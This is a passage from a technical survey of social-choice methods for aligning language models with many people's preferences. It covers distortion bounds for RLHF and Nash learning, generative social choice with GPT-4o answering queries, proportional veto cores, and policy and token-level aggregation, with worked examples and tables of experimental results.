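Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, argue that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch and is not a basic property of RLHF. Their B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the comparison distribution and the base policy. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is proportional to ηB, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is at most a constant times η, which is the best growth rate any rule can achieve.

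For example, if a response makes up 98% of the comparisons but only one in a million of the base policy's outputs, the logarithm of the ratio is about 14. The dependence on B is therefore mild. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The two papers do not contradict each other. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch between the distributions and leave open the case where they are equal. Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch and also analyse a version of RLHF that clips the rewards so that very high or low scores cannot dominate training.

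Which result applies depends on where developers get their responses. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from base policies, which is close to the favourable case. Olmo 3's candidates came from 22 other models, so its mismatch is probably larger. Sampling the compared responses from the current model would remove the mismatch, but it can remove responses that some people want, as happened in the feedback loop with the three colours.

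Both results assume that the two responses in a comparison are drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if developers choose the pairs in some other way, the distortion of standard training can be arbitrarily large for any η above zero, while Nash learning keeps its bound. The colour example suggests why indirect evidence is unreliable. If nobody compares red with blue, the fit ranks them by their results against green, and red does better against green even though a majority prefers blue to red. Real datasets pair responses systematically. Half of Olmo 3's method always pairs a large model's answer with a small model's, and Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models, shows new and highly ranked models more often.

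### Counting features instead of responses

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik bound the welfare loss independently of the length of the list, without relying on noise. They assume error-free rankings and linear utilities with d features, as in linear social choice. Each response's features and each person's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Each person's weights must also be a weighted average of the feature vectors of responses on the list, so that everyone finds something they value.

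| | Lottery | Single winner |
|---|---|---|
| Features known | Order √d | Between order d² and order d³ |
| Features unknown | At most order d | – |

If there are exactly d responses and each has a single feature of its own, this is the classical problem with m = d. Adding a copy of a response leaves d unchanged, so copies do not weaken the bounds.

The rule behind the d³ bound selects the response with the most of each feature, then holds a plurality vote among the selected responses, of which there are at most d. Every person puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature. Their weights are an average of the listed responses' feature vectors, so the response selected for that feature has at least 1/d of it. Their favourite selected response is therefore worth at least 1/d² to them. The plurality winner gets at least 1/d of the votes, so its average utility is at least 1/d³. No response can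 have an average utility above 1, so the best response's average is at most d³ times the winner's.

The vote involves at most d responses, however long the list is, but someone has to find the response with the most of each feature. This could work well with four features. For an embedding with 768 dimensions, √d is about 28 and d³ is about 450 million. Real embeddings also contain negative numbers, which the model excludes. The result is therefore more convincing for a few meaningful ratings than for a language model's internal features.

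### Guarantees for groups

Nash learning bounds the loss only for the population as a whole, so a small group can still do much worse. If a system has information about its users, such as their account settings, it can give different answers to different people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses such information to guarantee a distortion of at most K in every group at once, up to sampling error. It compares each group's average utility with what the group would get from the single distribution of responses that is best for it.

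When groups don't overlap, developers can simply run Nash learning on each one. Overlapping groups are harder, because someone who is both a student and a parent still gets only one distribution. Training separately for every combination of 20 groups could require over a million policies. Brodkey and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps one distribution for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the distributions for that user's groups, then updates them from the user's single comparison.

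The number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. It also grows with the number of candidate responses, m. It is proportional to m − 1 if each pair includes a response from the current policy, and to m(m − 1)/2 if pairs are chosen uniformly at random. For 100 responses, these factors are 99 and 4,950.

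A policy that uses information about users can do better than the usual benchmark. If half the population values only a and the other half values only b, every fixed distribution has an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that can tell the halves apart achieves 1. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the policy is allowed to give that response every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. But if the groups are unrelated to people's preferences, no algorithm can guarantee a distortion below K.

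Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used other ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This is a clear improvement, but choosing among four coffees is a much easier problem than handling open-ended text. Developers must also name the groups in advance. In the admissions example, low-income students would get a guarantee only if someone had listed them as a group and the system could recognise them.

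### What a second comparison adds

One alternative to maximising average utility is maximising Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities (unrelated to Nash learning). Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but the first has higher Nash welfare, because the product for one person from each half is 2 × 2 = 4, compared with 3 × 1 = 3 for the second.

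Single comparisons cannot support a goal like this. People split 50–50 between two responses if everyone is indifferent, but also if half strongly prefer each one. More generally, replacing indifferent people with equal numbers of people who have exactly opposite preferences does not change any of the preference probabilities.

Asking the same person twice can distinguish these cases. With η = 4.6, someone who is indifferent gives the same answer twice 50% of the time, and someone with a strong preference does so 98% of the time. This assumes people choose afresh each time instead of remembering their first answer.

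In the two populations of ten, asking each person to choose between a and b twice still would not show which response has the higher average, because exactly as many people would choose a twice as would choose b twice. Asking a third time would help, because 17.7% of people would choose a all three times in the first population and 15.3% in the second.

If utilities are linear, developers can learn more by asking about different pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe two such results, one by Chidambaram and colleagues for Bradley–Terry choices and one from *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) for error-free choices. In both cases, one comparison per person is not enough for egalitarian goals, but under mild conditions two per person identify the whole distribution of preferences, so developers could optimise any welfare function. Halpern and colleagues also mention that asking people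 to pick the best of three responses can reveal nearly as much, and that the time people take to decide may indicate how strongly they feel.

Developers may already have some of this information. The InstructGPT contractors ranked up to nine responses at a time, so each ranking shows how one person would choose between many pairs of responses. The standard loss adds these choices together without using the fact that the same person made them.

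## Can a guarantee cover every response a model could write?

A process can guarantee something about every response a model could write without listing them all, but it needs a way to obtain new responses and find out what people think of them. Researchers have proved two main guarantees of this kind. One requires a model that can find the best possible statement for any group of people. The other requires only samples from a model, but it gives very little weight to statements the model rarely writes.

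In ordinary democracy, too, whoever writes the list of options has a lot of power. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money, usually after a smaller group has cut their proposals down to a shortlist. Flanigan and Volić say that shortlisting has an immense influence on the result, but that researchers have studied it comparatively little.

### Queries instead of a list

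Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, proposed a process that turns many people's opinions on a topic into a short slate of statements. It starts with n people and the number k of statements to produce. It does not receive U, the set of all possible statements, or anyone's utilities. It learns about them through two kinds of query:

- A discriminative query, Disc(i, α), returns uᵢ(α), person i's utility for statement α.
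- A generative query, Gen(S, r), returns the statement in U whose r-th highest utility among the members of group S is as high as possible.

If r is the size of the group, the generative query looks for the statement that is best for the least satisfied member. If r = 1, the statement only has to suit one person.

Fish and colleagues first prove what the process guarantees if both queries return exact answers. They then use a language model to answer the queries and measure how accurate its answers are. The proof doesn't depend on any particular model, so it stays valid as models improve.

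The guarantee is a form of proportional representation called balanced justified representation. Suppose that k divides n, so that each statement should represent n/k people. A slate satisfies the axiom if there is some way to assign n/k people to each statement so that no group has a justified complaint. A group has one if:

- it contains at least n/k people,
- there is a statement α in U and a level θ such that every member values α at θ or more, and
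- every member values their assigned statement at less than θ.

The statement α can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has ever written.

Assigning the same number of people to each statement matters. Suppose 60 people hold one view, 30 hold another, and the slate has three statements. One statement for the 60 and two for the 30 would give everyone something they like, but the smaller group would get twice as many statements as the larger one. If each statement can represent only 30 people, half of the larger group is assigned a statement they dislike, and they have a justified complaint.

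### The greedy process and its proof

The process builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. Ask for Gen(S, n/k), where S contains everyone who does not yet have a statement.
2. Add the result to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the n/k people in S who value it most, assign them to it, and remove them from S.
4. Repeat until the slate has k statements.

In this small example, six people rate three possible statements from 0 to 6, and the slate has room for two:

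| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Statement B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Statement C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The third-highest rating is 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so the first query returns A. The process then assigns people 1, 2 and 3 to A. Among the other three people, the lowest rating is 0 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so the second query returns C. Person 4 would rather have B, but a justified complaint needs three people. B has the highest average rating but is not on the slate, because the axiom favors statements that suit some people very well.

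The proof starts with any group of at least n/k people who all value some statement α at θ or more. The process eventually assigns everyone, so there is a first round in which it assigns a member of this group. The whole group was still waiting when that round began, so the generative query could have returned α, which at least n/k waiting people valued at θ or more. The statement it did return must therefore also have at least n/k waiting people who value it at θ or more. The process assigns the n/k people who value that statement most, so all of them value it at θ or more. One of them belongs to the group, so the group has no justified complaint.

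This argument does not depend on the number of possible statements. U can even be infinite, provided that the generative query always has an answer. The query would have no answer for the earlier endless list, where every response is better than the one before. A rating scale with a finite number of levels avoids this problem, because at least one statement must then have the highest rating given.

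The common level θ also matters because, without it, the axiom can be impossible to satisfy. This stronger version would forbid any group of n/k people from all preferring the same other statement to their own, whatever their levels. Fish and colleagues give an example with six people in two separate trios, where the preferences within each trio form a Condorcet cycle. With three statements on the slate, any two people are a large enough group to claim one. One of the trios gets at most one statement, and two of its members will then always prefer the same other statement.

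### How many people fit into one query?

A generative query about 100 people needs a prompt that describes the opinions of all 100. This becomes impractical for a large population, so Fish and colleagues ask what happens if each query can cover only some of the people.

Suppose we choose five statements for 100 people, and each query can cover at most 16 people. All 100 like one popular statement, but every set of 16 people also has a statement that only they like. A query about any 16 people may return that statement instead of the popular one, because they like both equally. Five such statements satisfy at most 80 people. The remaining people number at least 20, which is enough for a justified complaint because they all like the popular statement. More queries don't help, because each one can return another statement that only 16 people like.

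Queries that cover an eighth of the population can work in principle, but the number required may be exponential. With 10,000 people and ten statements, the lower bound is about 3 × 10³⁵ queries.

These examples depend on every small group having a statement that nobody else likes, which Fish and colleagues consider implausible for real opinions. They therefore measure the complexity of preferences by a version of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Here it is the largest number d of people such that, for every subset of them, some statement reaches a certain level of utility for exactly the people in that subset. If people and statements are points in three dimensions, and people prefer closer statements, d is 4. A query about a random sample of people is then enough, with a sample size proportional to

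k⁴ · ( d + log(k/δ) )

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The total population does not appear in this formula, so the method could in theory work for a whole country. But with k = 5, d = 4 and δ = 0.05, the expression is already about 5,400, before multiplying by a constant. The theorem shows that population size is not a fundamental obstacle, but it doesn't make the prompts short.

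### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the process on Americans' opinions about abortion. They recruited 100 US residents with the same mix of gender and voting in the 2020 election as the country. The participants answered open questions about their views and rated how well each of five example statements captured their viewpoint, on a seven-point scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

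GPT-4o answered the discriminative queries. Its prompt contained a participant's answers and their ratings of four examples, and it predicted their rating of the fifth. The average error was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

The generative queries were harder. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the whole task in one prompt, its statements did not seem to change with the number r as they should. GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for people who already agreed, but poor at finding people who could agree. The researchers therefore used a clustering algorithm to find groups with similar views, had GPT-4o write a statement for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings. Current models are much better than GPT-4o, so a developer would probably get more accurate answers today.

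A new sample of 100 people then rated the five statements from the process and five more that GPT-4o had written in a single attempt after reading all the responses. For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| | Greedy process | GPT-4o in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
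| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a complaint based on the other slate | 5 | 9 |

These are impressive ratings for five statements on such a divisive topic, especially since the new participants had not helped produce them. The assignment explains some of the result, because the average rating over all ten statements was only 2.74. Assigning people after they have rated the statements is legitimate, since the axiom only requires that a good assignment exist. But the simple prompt had the same advantage and did almost as well, with 78 people giving their assigned statement one of the top two ratings, compared with 84 for the process.

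A justified complaint would have needed 20 people, and the largest group on either side had nine. However, the researchers could test each slate only against the five statements on the other slate, while the full guarantee covers every possible statement.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on the slate together with the statements that other participants wrote, and adopt the slate only if none of those statements gives a group a justified complaint. This protects people against a bad model, but it covers only the finite list of statements that participants wrote.

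### Budgets and imperfect queries

The proof assumes that queries are answered exactly, and it provides no guarantee if the answers are slightly wrong. In the follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a version of the guarantee that allows for errors. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a budget of B words, so the process can choose between a few long statements and many short ones.

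Each person controls an equal share of the word budget. With 80 people and 160 words, each person has two words, so it takes 20 people to claim a 40-word statement. Several European cities divide participatory budgets similarly, using the Method of Equal Shares. Flanigan and Volić report that in Wieliczka, Poland, 18% of voters got none of the projects they had approved under this rule, whereas funding the most popular projects first would have left 28% with none. That vote had a fixed list of projects, but it suggests that proportional shares can leave fewer people with nothing they approved.

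In the new process, a generative query specifies a group, a utility level and a maximum length. Among statements within that length, it returns the one that the most members of the group value at that level or higher. The process starts with the highest level and short statements. If the predicted supporters' shares add up to enough to cover a statement, the process adds the statement and removes as many supporters as were needed to cover it. Otherwise it tries longer statements, and then a lower level.

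Boehmer and colleagues consider four kinds of error:

| Error | Meaning | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| β | A predicted utility can be wrong by up to β | Complaints need an extra gap of 2β |
| δ | Supporters may value the generated statement at up to δ less than requested | Complaints need an extra gap of δ |
| γ | The statement may have only a share γ of the best one's supporters | Complaining groups must be 1/γ times as large |
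| μ | The model may search only up to a share μ of the permitted length | Complaining groups must be 1/μ times as large |

Suppose β is 1, δ is 0, and γ and μ are both 0.8. A group that would normally need 20 people then needs 32, because 20/(0.8 × 0.8) = 31.25. Every member must also value their assigned statement at more than two points below the level they could have had. The process guarantees that no such group exists, even if nobody knows how large the errors are.

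The prediction error counts twice because the process may underestimate the support for a good statement and reject it, then overestimate how much people like the statement it assigns to them. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can improve on 2β + δ, and that 1/(γμ) is close to the best possible factor when the slate has many statements.

The guarantee's weakness is that β is the largest error, not the average. The average error in the abortion pilot was 0.93, but if a single prediction can be wrong by three points on a seven-point scale, 2β is six points, the full width of the scale, and the guarantee rules out nothing. The bounds are probably too loose for ordinary errors, since in simulations with 60 artificial people and random errors, the process came much closer to proportional representation than its guarantee required.

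Boehmer and colleagues also built a working version, PROSE, in which GPT-4o answers the queries. They tested it on patients' reviews of two drugs and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Each drug dataset had 80 people and a limit of 160 words, and the Bowling Green dataset had 41 people and a limit of 164 words. The table gives the average rating, from 1 to 6, that people would give their assigned statement. The percentage in brackets is the share of 100 test statements that gave some group a justified complaint.

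| Dataset | PROSE | Clustering, then one statement per cluster | GPT-4o in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all scores equally common | 3.42 (19%) | 3.14 (30%) | 2.76 (65%) |
| Birth control, extreme and middle scores only | 3.87 (14%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.10 (36%) |
| Obesity | 3.39 (10%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.75 (39%) |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 (5%) | 2.79 (37%) | 3.06 (13%) |

PROSE did best on every dataset, but no person rated the statements. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, using a different and more elaborate prompt than PROSE's. Boehmer and colleagues report a relatively low correlation between the two sets of predictions, which makes the test more independent but also means that at least one of the prompts predicts people's preferences poorly. The test statements came from PROSE's own run, which probably favours PROSE, since it had already considered them. But GPT-4o's single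 attempt was given the best possible assignment according to the final ratings, and PROSE was not.

### One statement for everybody

A slate can satisfy people who disagree by giving them different statements. Chooi and colleagues instead want a single statement that represents common ground, like the output of the Habermas machine. A minority then can't have its own statement, so Chooi and colleagues let it block the statements it likes least.

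Let D be a distribution over statements, such as the output of a language model for a given prompt. A group T out of n people can block statement a if there is a set S of statements that every member of the group prefers to a, and

D(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

where D(S) is the probability that a statement drawn from D belongs to S. The ε-proportional veto core contains every statement that no group can block. The table shows how many of the model's statements a group must prefer:

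| Group's share of the population | With ε = 0 | With ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than 0% | More than 10% |
| 60% | More than 40% | More than 50% |
| 30% | More than 70% | More than 80% |
| 10% | More than 90% | Cannot block |

The condition applies to every possible group, so nobody has to name the groups in advance. Chooi and colleagues contrast this with platforms such as Polis, which look for statements with high approval in each of several clusters of users.

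With ε = 0, the core can be empty. Suppose the model can write infinitely many responses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It writes response i with probability 1/2ⁱ, and everyone prefers each response to the one before it. The whole population can then block every response, because the next one is better and has a positive probability. With ε = 0.1, the population can block a response only if the model writes something better more than 10% of the time. The probability of writing something better is 12.5% for response 3 and 6.25% for response 4, so the core contains every response from number 4 onwards. Together, these responses have a probability of 12.5%.

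To prove that the core always has a probability of at least ε, Chooi and colleagues imagine that people take turns to veto statements. Each of the n people vetoes the statements they like least among those that remain, up to a total probability of (1 − ε)/n. After everyone has had a turn, statements with a total probability of ε are left.

No group can block any of these survivors. Suppose a group T could block survivor a with a set S. The members of T prefer everything in S to a, so while a was still available, all their vetoes fell outside S. Those vetoes had a total probability of (1 − ε)|T|/n, which is at least |T|/n − ε. By the definition of blocking, the statements outside S have a total probability below |T|/n − ε. The group would therefore have vetoed all of them, including a, which contradicts the assumption that a survived.

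### Thirty samples or ten thousand

Since the core has a probability of at least ε, the probability that none of m independent samples is in the core is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. So log(1/δ)/ε samples are enough to include a member of the core with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 30 samples.

But someone still has to find out which of the 30 statements it is. Chooi and colleagues give a simple algorithm for this:

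1. Draw τ statements from the model.
2. Pick a random person and remove the remaining statement that this person likes least.
3. Repeat the second step until only one statement is left.

The proof requires

τ = (8/ε²) · log( (32/(ε²δ)) · log( 32/(ε²δ) ) )

With the same ε and δ, 32/(ε²δ) is 64,000, and its natural logarithm is about 11.07. The product of these two numbers is about 708,000, whose natural logarithm is about 13.47. Multiplying that by 800 gives roughly 10,800 statements, or 360 times as many as it takes to include an acceptable one.

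The proof has two parts. The first shows that no group within the sample can block the winner, which is the last statement left, even with ε = 0. Suppose a group of participants all prefer every statement in a set S to the winner. Each of them removed a statement they liked less than the winner, so none of the statements they removed is in S. S is therefore too small for the group to block the winner.

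The other part extends the result from the sample to the whole population. If a sampled statement lies outside the ε-core, at least one group can block it using a set of statements it prefers. For each of the τ statements, the sample only has to contain roughly the right share of one such group and of its set, not of all 2ⁿ possible groups, which are far too many to represent accurately. If both shares are within ε/4 of their true values, the group can still block the statement within the sample. The number of samples therefore doesn't depend on the size of the population or on the number of statements the model could write.

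Chooi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always succeed with fewer samples than some constant times log(1/δ)/ε². In their example, the model writes only two statements, and half of the population prefers each. If one statement makes up slightly more than 60% of the output and ε = 0.1, its supporters can block the other. To find the acceptable statement, an algorithm has to work out which one is more common. About 65 samples are enough to distinguish a 60–40 split from a 40–60 split with 95% reliability, so this example doesn't show that 10,800 are needed. The growth with 1/ε² is unavoidable, but the large constant in the formula may come mostly from the way the bound was proved.

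Nobody could pick their least favourite from thousands of statements at once. Comparing two at a time is easier, and finding the least favourite of x statements this way takes x − 1 comparisons. At the size the formula requires, this adds up to about 58 million comparisons. In the worst case, no other method of finding an unblocked statement in the sample needs substantially fewer.

### Voting rules and generated statements

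Chooi and colleagues tested a much smaller version with simulated people. For each of six political topics, GPT-5 mini played 100 people with detailed personal descriptions. It wrote one statement for each person and then ranked all 100 statements from each person's perspective. The distribution D gave every statement the same weight. Several voting rules were then used to choose a statement from the rankings of 20 random people over 20 random statements.

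The researchers measured each chosen statement by its critical ε, the smallest ε for which it belongs to the core of the full population, so lower values are better. To represent their own approach, they used veto by consumption, an existing rule that also finds a statement nobody in the sample can block. The table gives average critical ε values in percentage points.

| Method | Abortion | Range over the other five topics |
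|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Borda | 0.75 | 0.05–0.25 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.30–0.40 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 0.50–2.33 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 1.28–4.60 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 0.72–1.08 |

The veto rule did best, as expected, because it was designed to meet this criterion. It did almost perfectly with only 20 people and 20 statements, which also suggests that the formula requires far larger samples than are usually necessary. Plurality did worse than choosing a statement at random on every topic, probably because it rewards a statement for having passionate supporters and ignores the people who hate it. Borda came second, despite its problems with copies, because a statement that many people rank near the bottom gets a low score.

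On topics other than abortion, the differences matter little in practice. A random statement had an average critical value of about one percentage point, so nearly any statement would be acceptable with ε = 0.1. The rules ranked in the same order on PrefLib, a library of real preference data, but those preferences were not about generated text.

The researchers also had a language model write new common-ground statements directly, with different amounts of information. They repeated this with a population made up only of simulated conservatives. These are the results for abortion, again in percentage points:

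| Method | Mixed population | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Model knows only the topic | 1.03 | 27.75 |
| Model reads 20 statements | 0.55 | 23.13 |
| Model reads 20 statements and their rankings | 0.30 | 19.80 |
| Model reads descriptions of 20 people | 0.30 | 10.65 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 17.51 |

In the mixed population, the model's statements did better than Schulze's rule even when the model was given only the topic. With conservative voters, three of the four versions did worse than a random statement. The model seems to have written a compromise for the general public, although it was given information about the people it was supposed to represent. The effect was smaller on most other topics, but it is still a good reason to let votes decide instead of relying on a model to identify common ground.

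### Optimising or sampling

The generative query that Fish and colleagues use optimises over every possible statement. It has to find the best one, however rarely the model would write it by chance. This makes the guarantee very strong and nearly impossible to verify. Nobody can calculate the true optimum, so the researchers could only compare generated statements with ones participants had written.

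Chooi and colleagues need only samples, which any language model can provide, but a statement then counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose everyone prefers a certain compromise to the chosen statement, but the model writes that compromise only once in 500 samples. With ε = 0.1, the chosen statement stays in the core, so the guarantee doesn't even include unanimity. With ε = 0.001, the population could block it, but the formula would then require about 186 million samples.

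Sampling also gives power to whoever chooses the distribution. With ε = 0.01, a group of 30% of people can block a statement if the group prefers more than 71% of the model's responses to that statement. If a developer changes the prompt so that this share falls from 75% to 65%, the group loses its veto, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The slate process has no distribution to manipulate in this way.

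A uniform distribution over all possible statements is not neutral. Chooi and colleagues give an example in which the alternatives are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 people like only 0 while one person likes only 1. A uniform distribution gives zero probability to both 0 and 1, the only alternatives anyone wants. They suggest giving more weight to alternatives that people value more. Under this weighting, a statement is the only member of the core if it has more than half of the total utility and at least a share 1/2 + ε of the population ranks it first. However, setting the weights requires knowing everyone's utilities, and a developer who already knew them would have little need for the algorithm.

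The slate process uses the model's predictions to compare statements and to decide whom each one represents, so it can fail at every step if the model predicts people's preferences badly. If the model consistently underestimates how much a minority likes certain statements, the slate could end up with no statement that represents that minority, and its members would never see the ones the process rejected.

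The veto process can avoid this problem, since real people can answer its questions. With 20 statements, it needs 19 random people and 190 comparisons, an average of ten per person. That is feasible for a real group, although the formal guarantee does not cover such a small sample. If a model answers for them, the guarantee applies to the simulated population, and its value for real people depends on how accurate the simulation is. The experiments cannot measure that accuracy, because the same simulated rankings served as both the votes and the standard for judging the winner.

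## What if the alternatives are policies instead of responses?

A policy gives a probability to every response a model could write. If people can compare whole policies, a developer can look for the best policy without first choosing a list of responses.

Asking people to compare policies directly would be difficult. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may find it hard to compare probability distributions, so researchers usually work out these preferences from people's views of single responses. Nash learning does this with win rates: one policy beats another if people usually prefer its response. Win rates can form a cycle even for one person with a consistent ranking. Suppose someone ranks nine responses from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three policies each choose evenly among three of them:

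- Policy A gives 2, 4 or 9.
- Policy B gives 1, 6 or 8.
- Policy C gives 3, 5 or 7.

Policy A beats policy B, B beats C and C beats A, each 5/9 of the time. Ranking policies by expected utility avoids this cycle, because each policy then has a single value for each person. But it requires knowing each person's utilities, which comparisons of responses only partly reveal.

### Volume instead of counting

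*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses expected utility. It studies systems that move between a finite number of states and choose an action in each one. Each person has their own reward for each action in each state. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the frequencies with which it takes each action in each state, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A person's expected reward from a policy is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by that person's rewards.

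The simplest way to choose a policy is to add up everyone's rewards, but the result depends on the scale of each person's rewards, which can't be learned from their behaviour. Doubling one person's rewards doubles their influence without changing which policies they prefer. Voting rules avoid this problem by using only the order of each person's preferences. Borda, however, counts how many alternatives each person ranks below a given one, so it can't be applied directly to policies, because there are infinitely many of them.

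Alamdari and colleagues replace the count with a volume:

Fᵢ(π) = (volume of the policies that person i values no more than π) / (volume of all policies)

Borda then chooses the policy with the highest sum of Fᵢ(π) over all people. To apply this to the five people and three colours, suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0. The policies form a triangle with one colour at each corner.

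| Policy | F for each of the two who prefer red | F for each of the three who prefer blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Always blue | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Red 73%, blue 27% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 3.91 |

The mixture in the last row is the winner. Ordinary Borda would always choose red if all three colours came up equally often.

Copies still affect the result when policies are measured by volume. If the list contains two identical blues, the policies form a tetrahedron, and policies that often output blue take up more of its volume. The winning mixture then contains only 51% red, although nobody's preferences have changed. Measuring volume is equivalent to drawing policies uniformly at random, and what counts as uniform depends on which responses are treated as separate.

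### What volume can guarantee

For any number of people, there is a policy that everyone rates at least as highly as a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. This policy is the centroid, the average of all the points in the shape. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of such a shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policies that a person values exactly as much as the centroid lie on such a cut, and the policies on one side of it are worse for that person, so each person finds at least 1/e of all policies worse than the centroid.

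No higher figure is possible in general. Suppose there are many responses, and for each one there is a person who objects only to that response. Every policy must give at least one response an average or higher probability, and the person who objects to it will like only about 37% of policies less. (The example that Alamdari and colleagues give has each person *want* a different response. By their own definition, an even mixture then beats about 63% of policies for everyone, so that example doesn't establish the limit.)

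The centroid ignores what people want, so it is usually a poor choice. A better method is to search for the highest percentage that some policy can achieve for everyone at once. A computer can do this efficiently if it can estimate volumes, and the same is true of a volume version of the proportional veto core. Other rules are harder:

| Rule | Difficulty of finding the winner |
|---|---|
| Highest percentage for everyone | Efficient, given the volumes |
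| Approval, where people approve policies better than a share α of the rest | Efficient for α up to 1/e, NP-hard above 7/8 |
| Plurality | NP-hard, even to approximate well |
| Borda | Unknown |

A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving every case of it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Plurality is hard because the winner is the policy that is perfect for the most people. No policy can be perfect for two people who want different actions in the same state, so finding the winner means finding the largest group without any such pair, a well-known hard problem. Standard optimisation software can still handle moderate cases.

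Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules in a simulation with five warehouses and an inspector who could visit one at a time. Ten simulated people cared about different warehouses, and the scale of each person's penalties for incidents was chosen at random. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, the rule that maximises everyone's percentage scored 0.06 and Borda scored 0.10, while adding up rewards scored 0.20 and helping the worst-off person scored 0.21. But the researchers put everyone's results on the same scale before measuring inequality, which favours rules that ignore scale. Ignoring scale would be a mistake if larger penalties meant that a person had more to lose, as they would for the low-income students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant.

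The simulation had 243 states and six actions. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states and actions requires better algorithms. When a language model writes text, each unfinished text is a separate state, so the number of states is as unmanageable as the number of responses.

### Choosing a statement token by token

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies a similar idea to text. A group of people write their opinions on an issue, and the system writes a statement for the whole group. Each participant's stand-in is a language model prompted with that person's opinion. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token or ends the statement. At every step, a separate reference model proposes B tokens, so the possible statements form a tree with at most Bᴸ complete statements of up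 to L tokens.

The utility of statement X for person i is Pᵢ(X), the probability that i's stand-in would write exactly X. Pᵢ(X) is the product of the probabilities the stand-in gives to each token in X. For a lottery p over statements, Uᵢ(p) is the average utility for i of a statement drawn from p.

Blair and Larson want a lottery in the ex-ante core, which means that no group has a reason to reject it before the draw. A group S can block p if there is another lottery q such that

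(|S|/n) · Uᵢ(q) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every member i, with strict inequality for at least one

In other words, the group would do better by controlling only its proportional share of the probability and getting nothing from the rest.

The lottery that maximises Nash welfare is always in the core. If p maximises this product of utilities, it also maximises the sum of their logarithms. Moving slightly towards any other lottery q therefore cannot increase this sum, which implies

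Σ Uᵢ(q) / Uᵢ(p) ≤ n, summed over all participants

If a group S could block p, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one member's would be higher. The members' ratios alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible. Suppose seven of ten stand-ins would write only statement A and the other three would write only statement B. The best lottery gives A 70% and B 30%, whatever the stand-ins' exact probabilities are.

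The system can produce this lottery one token at a time. If two statements with probabilities of 30% and 20% begin with "Lower the voting age", and no others do, the system starts with those words 50% of the time. When it does, it continues with the rest of the first statement 60% of the time.

Calculating the lottery requires the complete tree. With only two choices per token, there are about 10¹⁵ possible statements of 50 tokens. Blair and Larson suggest choosing several tokens at once to shrink the tree, but the guarantee then covers only the statements that remain. They prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large, since the smaller tree may omit the one statement everybody likes. The candidate set is therefore still fixed, and consists of the statements in the tree, which the reference model selects.

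### One statement for the worst-off participant

A lottery can be fair before the draw and still produce a statement that some participants dislike. For a single statement, Blair and Larson instead try to maximise the lowest log-probability that any participant's stand-in gives it. They have no guarantee for this goal, but they use two approximate searches:

- Beam search keeps the few best unfinished statements, extends each one by a token, and again keeps the best.
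- Lookahead search examines every continuation a few tokens ahead, adds the first token of the best one, and repeats.

In both cases, a language model then edits the result.

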